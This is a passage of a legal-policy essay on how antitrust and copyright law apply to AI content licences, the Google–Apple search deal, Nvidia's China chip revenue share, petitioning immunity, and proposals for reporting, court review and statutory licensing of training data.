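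Breyer's inference of market power from the payment itself does not work for news licences, because small developers such as Mistral also buy them. Amazon is huge in retail and cloud computing but does not dominate AI models. Google dominates search, and Universal is the only company that can license its recordings. Nvidia dominates AI chips, but the government could name a price because it could refuse permission.

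The size of the payment is the strongest evidence in Google's case. Some generic drug makers received more for settling than they could have earned by winning their patent suits. Apple likewise expected in 2018 to earn less in the first five years with its own search engine than with Google's. Mehta later predicted that Apple would keep Google as its default without any payment, which makes $20 billion a year even harder to explain. Google's best answer is that Microsoft might have bought the default position for Bing.

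Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for the Times, which gets $20 million to $25 million a year from Amazon. If display and live access are worth $20 million to Amazon, it paid little or nothing for training. If they are worth $5 million, it paid at least $15 million for something that developers say needs no permission. Universal and Udio have not announced a price. Because Udio is paying, an investigator would have to look for value going back to Udio, such as a cheap licence in return for closing its platform.

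The chip payment looks like the result of haggling. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress this week that President Trump asked for half the proceeds from the H200 chip, Huang offered 15 percent, and they settled on 25. A fee for processing applications would depend on the cost of processing, and a security risk does not shrink when the seller pays more. The sums have probably been small so far, since Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported in July that very few of the chips had reached China.

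All four pairs had other options. Google could have bought its position one year at a time without exclusivity, as Mehta's order now requires. Universal could have let Udio's customers download a limited number of songs, as Warner did with Suno. The Times can license the same articles to other developers, and may be free to do so already. The government could have decided each chip licence on security grounds and taxed Nvidia's profits in the usual way.

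In the table, the bottom row gives the fact an outsider would need to reach a verdict or to complete one.

| | Amazon and The New York Times | Universal and Udio | Google and Apple | Chip revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to competition | Possible, through fair use rulings | Some, since Udio's songs cannot leave its platform | Yes | Little; the risk is to export control |
| Justification | Good | Good only if the training infringed | Inadequate, according to the trial judge | Explains the sales, not the charge |
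| Market power | Doubtful | Universal has it | Google has it | Nvidia has it, but the government could refuse permission |
| Unexplained payment | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | Yes |
| Less harmful option | A non-exclusive licence, if this one is exclusive | Limited downloads | One-year, non-exclusive contracts | Licensing without payment |
| Verdict | None possible | None possible | Entrenches Google, unless the appeal succeeds | None possible |
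| Missing fact | Whether the licence is exclusive; the price of training alone | What Udio got for closing its platform | Whether Apple's price for Gemini is a further concession | Whether officials would have refused any sale without the money |

### Deals that antitrust cannot reach

Antitrust law probably could not be used against the chip arrangement, even if the arrangement had failed every part of the drug settlement test. The Sherman Act does not apply to the federal government, and two immunities protect many private companies that make deals with public authorities.

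One protects petitioning, which means asking the government to act. Lawyers call it Noerr-Pennington immunity, after two Supreme Court cases. In the first, railroads had run a deceptive campaign for laws that would ruin the trucking industry. The Court held that the Sherman Act governs business and not politics, so the railroads were immune even if their only aim was to destroy a competitor. The immunity does not cover shams, in which a company uses the government process itself, rather than its outcome, to hurt a rival.

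The other is state action immunity, which came up in the challenge to New York's escrow laws. When private companies restrict competition, this immunity protects them only if the state has clearly expressed its policy and actively supervises their conduct.

The tobacco settlement met only one of these two conditions. Cigarette wholesalers sued the manufacturers, arguing that the settlement had created a cartel. A company that lost 10 percent of its market share to outsiders might be able to cut its payments to the states by as much as 24 percent, but a state could avoid the cut by passing and enforcing an escrow law. Every state therefore had a financial reason to protect the companies from new competitors. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Company, Inc. v. Philip Morris Incorporated* (2001), the Third Circuit accepted that the states had a clear policy but denied state action immunity because they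 did not review the companies' prices.

The tobacco companies won because the judges treated negotiating a settlement with a state as petitioning the government. Another court had already protected two Chicago cab companies that dropped their lawsuits against the city in return for a favourable ordinance. In 1998, Congress refused to pass a national tobacco deal that included an antitrust exemption, but the companies got much the same protection without it. The Ninth Circuit also upheld the dismissal of a smoker's price-fixing claim (*Sanders v. Brown*, 2007, on FindLaw).

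Settlements between private parties get less protection. Competition Policy International's *Noerr-Pennington’s Furtherance Standard for Petitioning Immunity* argues that they should have no immunity, because a contract that ends a lawsuit does not ask the government for anything. When the AndroGel case went back to the trial court, the judge rejected the drug companies' claim of immunity. According to Robins Kaplan's *FTC v. Actavis, Inc. (In re Androgel Antitrust Litigation (II) (N.D. Ga.)*, one reason was that the settlement had not involved the court or disclosed everything the companies had agreed.

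Universal's settlement with Udio and Google's contract with Apple are therefore open to antitrust challenge. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general and its ballot measure campaign with Common Sense Media probably are not. But the immunity should not cover private side agreements. If AI companies met to negotiate a safety rule with a state and also agreed on prices, asking for the rule would not excuse the price fixing.

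Any protection for entrants in a public deal therefore has to come from the deal itself. Lemley and Noti-Victor want regulators to be wary when incumbents ask for rules, to consult outsiders, and to consider exempting small companies for a limited time. California's SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers. But a generous exemption for startups would have covered Character.AI, which was far smaller than OpenAI when Sewell Setzer died. His mother blamed its product for his death.

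### Reporting deals and reviewing settlements

Most of the missing facts in the table are contract terms, and a reporting duty would reveal them to a regulator. Undisguised payments have almost vanished from drug settlements since companies had to start filing those settlements, though court rulings are responsible for much of that change. Lemley and Noti-Victor suggest a similar duty for intellectual property and antitrust disputes, and for other disputes between current or potential competitors. The duty would also have to cover large licences and distribution contracts, because a rule limited to lawsuits would miss both Amazon's licence and Google's payments to Apple.

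The number of filings would be manageable. Jurcys and Fenwick counted about 280 AI licensing deals up to April 2026, and drug companies filed 245 settlements in 2018 alone. Reviewing the AI contracts would take more skill than reviewing drug settlements, where FTC staff know to look for a payment and an entry date. In an AI contract, they would have to check for exclusivity, related agreements, releases of legal claims, and promises to charge other developers at least as much. They would also have to ask for a separate price for training.

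Reporting also does little to help an entrant if the agency doesn't publish the contracts, and the FTC was years late in publishing even its counts of drug settlements. Publishing every price could backfire, because sellers who can see each other's prices find it easier to keep them high. After Denmark's competition authority began publishing individual concrete suppliers' prices in 1993, prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. A regulator could avoid this by publishing the restrictive clauses and keeping the prices confidential.

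Court review would go further, since a judge could reject a settlement. Lemley and Noti-Victor want judges to consider outsiders' interests when competitors settle or when the dispute concerns intellectual property, and to invite comments if they see a risk. They point to class actions, where judges already review settlements. In February 2025 a California judge rejected a settlement with Align Technology, which makes Invisalign braces, because it would have compensated customers with coupons, which would have sent them back to the company they accused of monopoly. Part of News Corp's payment from OpenAI is credit for OpenAI's technology, which raises a similar concern, but no judge had to approve that contract.

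This rule would catch a settlement like the one Google proposed over books. It would also have let a startup comment on Anthropic's settlement with authors, though this probably wouldn't have changed the result, since outsiders had little to object to. The main difficulty is that both sides want the judge to approve the settlement, so neither has a reason to point out problems. Judges can also overreach. In 1995, one rejected the government's antitrust settlement with Microsoft as too weak, and an appeals court reversed him. Review also takes time, and rivals could use the comment period to delay a settlement they dislike. Lemley and Noti-Victor would exempt most suits by individuals, so families like the Raines would not have to wait.

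### What courts do with licences and old rulings

Judges could also leave the deals alone but limit their effect on other companies. Lemley and Noti-Victor want judges to give private licences little or no weight when deciding whether training harms a market. If Amazon's licence could not affect anyone else's case, Amazon would have no reason to overpay for it in the hope of burdening competitors. This approach would need no new statute. The court in the Google books case did something similar in 2015, when it found fair use even though the abandoned settlement suggested that publishers and Google could have run a licensing system.

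Courts and agencies have also learned to distrust the prices written into contracts. The board that now sets American music royalties examines the deals each side offers as evidence much more closely than the arbitrators in the Yahoo dispute did. In a patent case against Google, EcoFactor relied on licences stating that their lump-sum payments reflected a particular royalty rate. Lemley and Noti-Victor criticised the judges who accepted this, and in 2025 the full Federal Circuit ordered a new trial on damages.

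Copyright owners who really do have a market, such as stock photo agencies, would struggle to prove what unlicensed copying costs them if they could not show a judge their sales. Lemley and Noti-Victor would prefer courts to rely on prices that came out of actual rulings, but nearly all licences are voluntary, so that would leave almost no evidence. Their approach would also suit Stability AI, which Lemley represents. A narrower rule seems better. An owner who relies on a licence should have to show the court the whole contract, including credits and side agreements, and the judge should give it less weight if the buyer had a reason to inflate the price. The webcasting arbitrators rejected most of the record industry's contracts on roughly these grounds but still let Yahoo's inflated price influence the fee, so even careful judges will make mistakes.

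Refusing to erase rulings is the proposal with the fewest drawbacks. After a judge rules, the parties sometimes settle and ask her to withdraw the decision (vacatur). Suppose Suno wins on fair use and then settles with Universal and Sony on condition that the judge withdraws the ruling. Other music generators could no longer use the judgment to stop the labels from arguing the same point again. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that a settlement does not ordinarily justify an appeals court in erasing the judgment below, though in that case only one side wanted it erased. Trial judges have more freedom, and Lemley and Noti-Victor want them to refuse as well. Some settlements would then fail because the loser cares more about the ruling than the money. But the loser could still appeal, and the appeals court's ruling would bind more courts. The rule would not have affected Anthropic's settlement,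 which left Judge Alsup's opinion in place.

### Exclusivity and standard terms

Lemley and Noti-Victor would ban a few kinds of agreement outright, including pay-for-delay, promises between competitors not to compete, and buying a competitor to end its antitrust suit. A ban on promises not to compete might have covered Microsoft's promise not to pursue artificial general intelligence on its own. But OpenAI had an honest reason to want that promise, so a court should at least hear the explanation.

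A ban on exclusive training licences would deal with the danger that worries Jing most, and would be quicker than an ordinary antitrust case, which can take years, as Google's has. But it would also block harmless deals. A startup building a medical assistant may need exclusive rights to one publisher's archive to persuade investors that a larger company won't copy its product. Limiting the ban to the biggest developers would solve that problem, but lawyers could still write contracts that avoid it. Peukert warns that volume discounts, preferential terms or early access can have effects similar to exclusivity. For example, Amazon could receive the Times's articles an hour before anyone else under a licence that was not formally exclusive.

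Lawmakers could instead require an owner who licenses one developer to offer the same terms to every developer. That would help a startup that a publisher had ignored. It would not have helped Ross, because Thomson Reuters had not licensed its headnotes to any AI developer and could have kept refusing everyone. Some owners might stop licensing altogether rather than lose the right to choose their customers.

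Collective licences spare developers from finding and bargaining with every owner. The law firm Steptoe suggests the music societies ASCAP and BMI as a model, since they sell broadcasters permission to play a whole catalogue for one fee. Such a society is also a group of competing sellers that sets a single price. The Justice Department sued ASCAP and BMI for that reason, and they have operated under court decrees since 1941. A pool of publishers would need similar supervision, especially if it grew so large that no developer could do without it.

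Startups might want to bargain as a group too. The European Commission has proposed protecting some companies that negotiate patent licences together, but the US Justice Department has compared groups like these to a "buyers' cartel".

Peukert would go furthest, with a statutory licence. Any developer could train on copyrighted web material by paying a regulated fee, which a public board would adjust from time to time. Collecting societies would distribute the money to large and small copyright owners. Peukert discloses that he belongs to two societies that might do this, GEMA and VG WORT. At a rate of 3 percent of revenue, OpenAI would have paid about $390 million for 2025, and a startup with revenue of $1 million would pay $30,000. The startup could afford that, and no owner could refuse it a licence.

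The drawback of a statutory licence is that training may turn out to be fair use, in which case every entrant would be paying for something the law already allowed, much as happened when Congress settled the streaming services' second royalty. The board would probably also look at existing contracts when setting its fee, so incumbents could influence the price everyone pays. If the courts reject fair use, a statutory licence becomes much more attractive, because entrants would otherwise realistically have to buy permission from owners who can refuse. Congress therefore has good reason to wait for the appeals courts before choosing.

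### Is existing law enough?

Some critics think most of these proposals confuse copyright law with antitrust law. In PYMNTS's *Generative AI Forces Copyright and Antitrust to Collide*, Daryl Lim, a law professor at Penn State, calls fair use copyright's internal safeguard for competition. He says companies face contradictory commands if antitrust law punishes conduct that copyright law allows. He would use antitrust only where a company demonstrably shuts others out, for example through an exclusive contract for computing power.

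The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, makes a similar argument about Google's search summaries. Its *Groundhog Day for Publishers* describes a new AI company with no market power that answers questions from news articles. Publishers lose readers to it, just as they do to Google, but antitrust law gives them no case against it. ICLE concludes that copyright law should decide whether publishers get paid. Competition authorities should instead ask whether Google's place at the top of its own search results keeps other AI assistants from reaching users. Britain's competition authority has not waited for the copyright rulings and now requires Google to let publishers keep their articles out of AI answers, a measure it proposed in January.

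The critics are right that antitrust is a poor way to get publishers paid, since a payment can leave Google's advantage over other AI companies untouched. But copyright law alone has a gap, because a judge deciding fair use hears from the owner and the developer, while a startup that might later have to buy a licence can at most file a brief. Giving private licences less weight in that decision would narrow the gap within copyright law, so Lim could accept it without supporting a new role for antitrust.

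Jing thinks existing antitrust law can deal with exclusive licences, and it probably can. But no one can apply it until someone outside the contract knows that the licence is exclusive, and outsiders cannot yet check this even for News Corp's licence to OpenAI.
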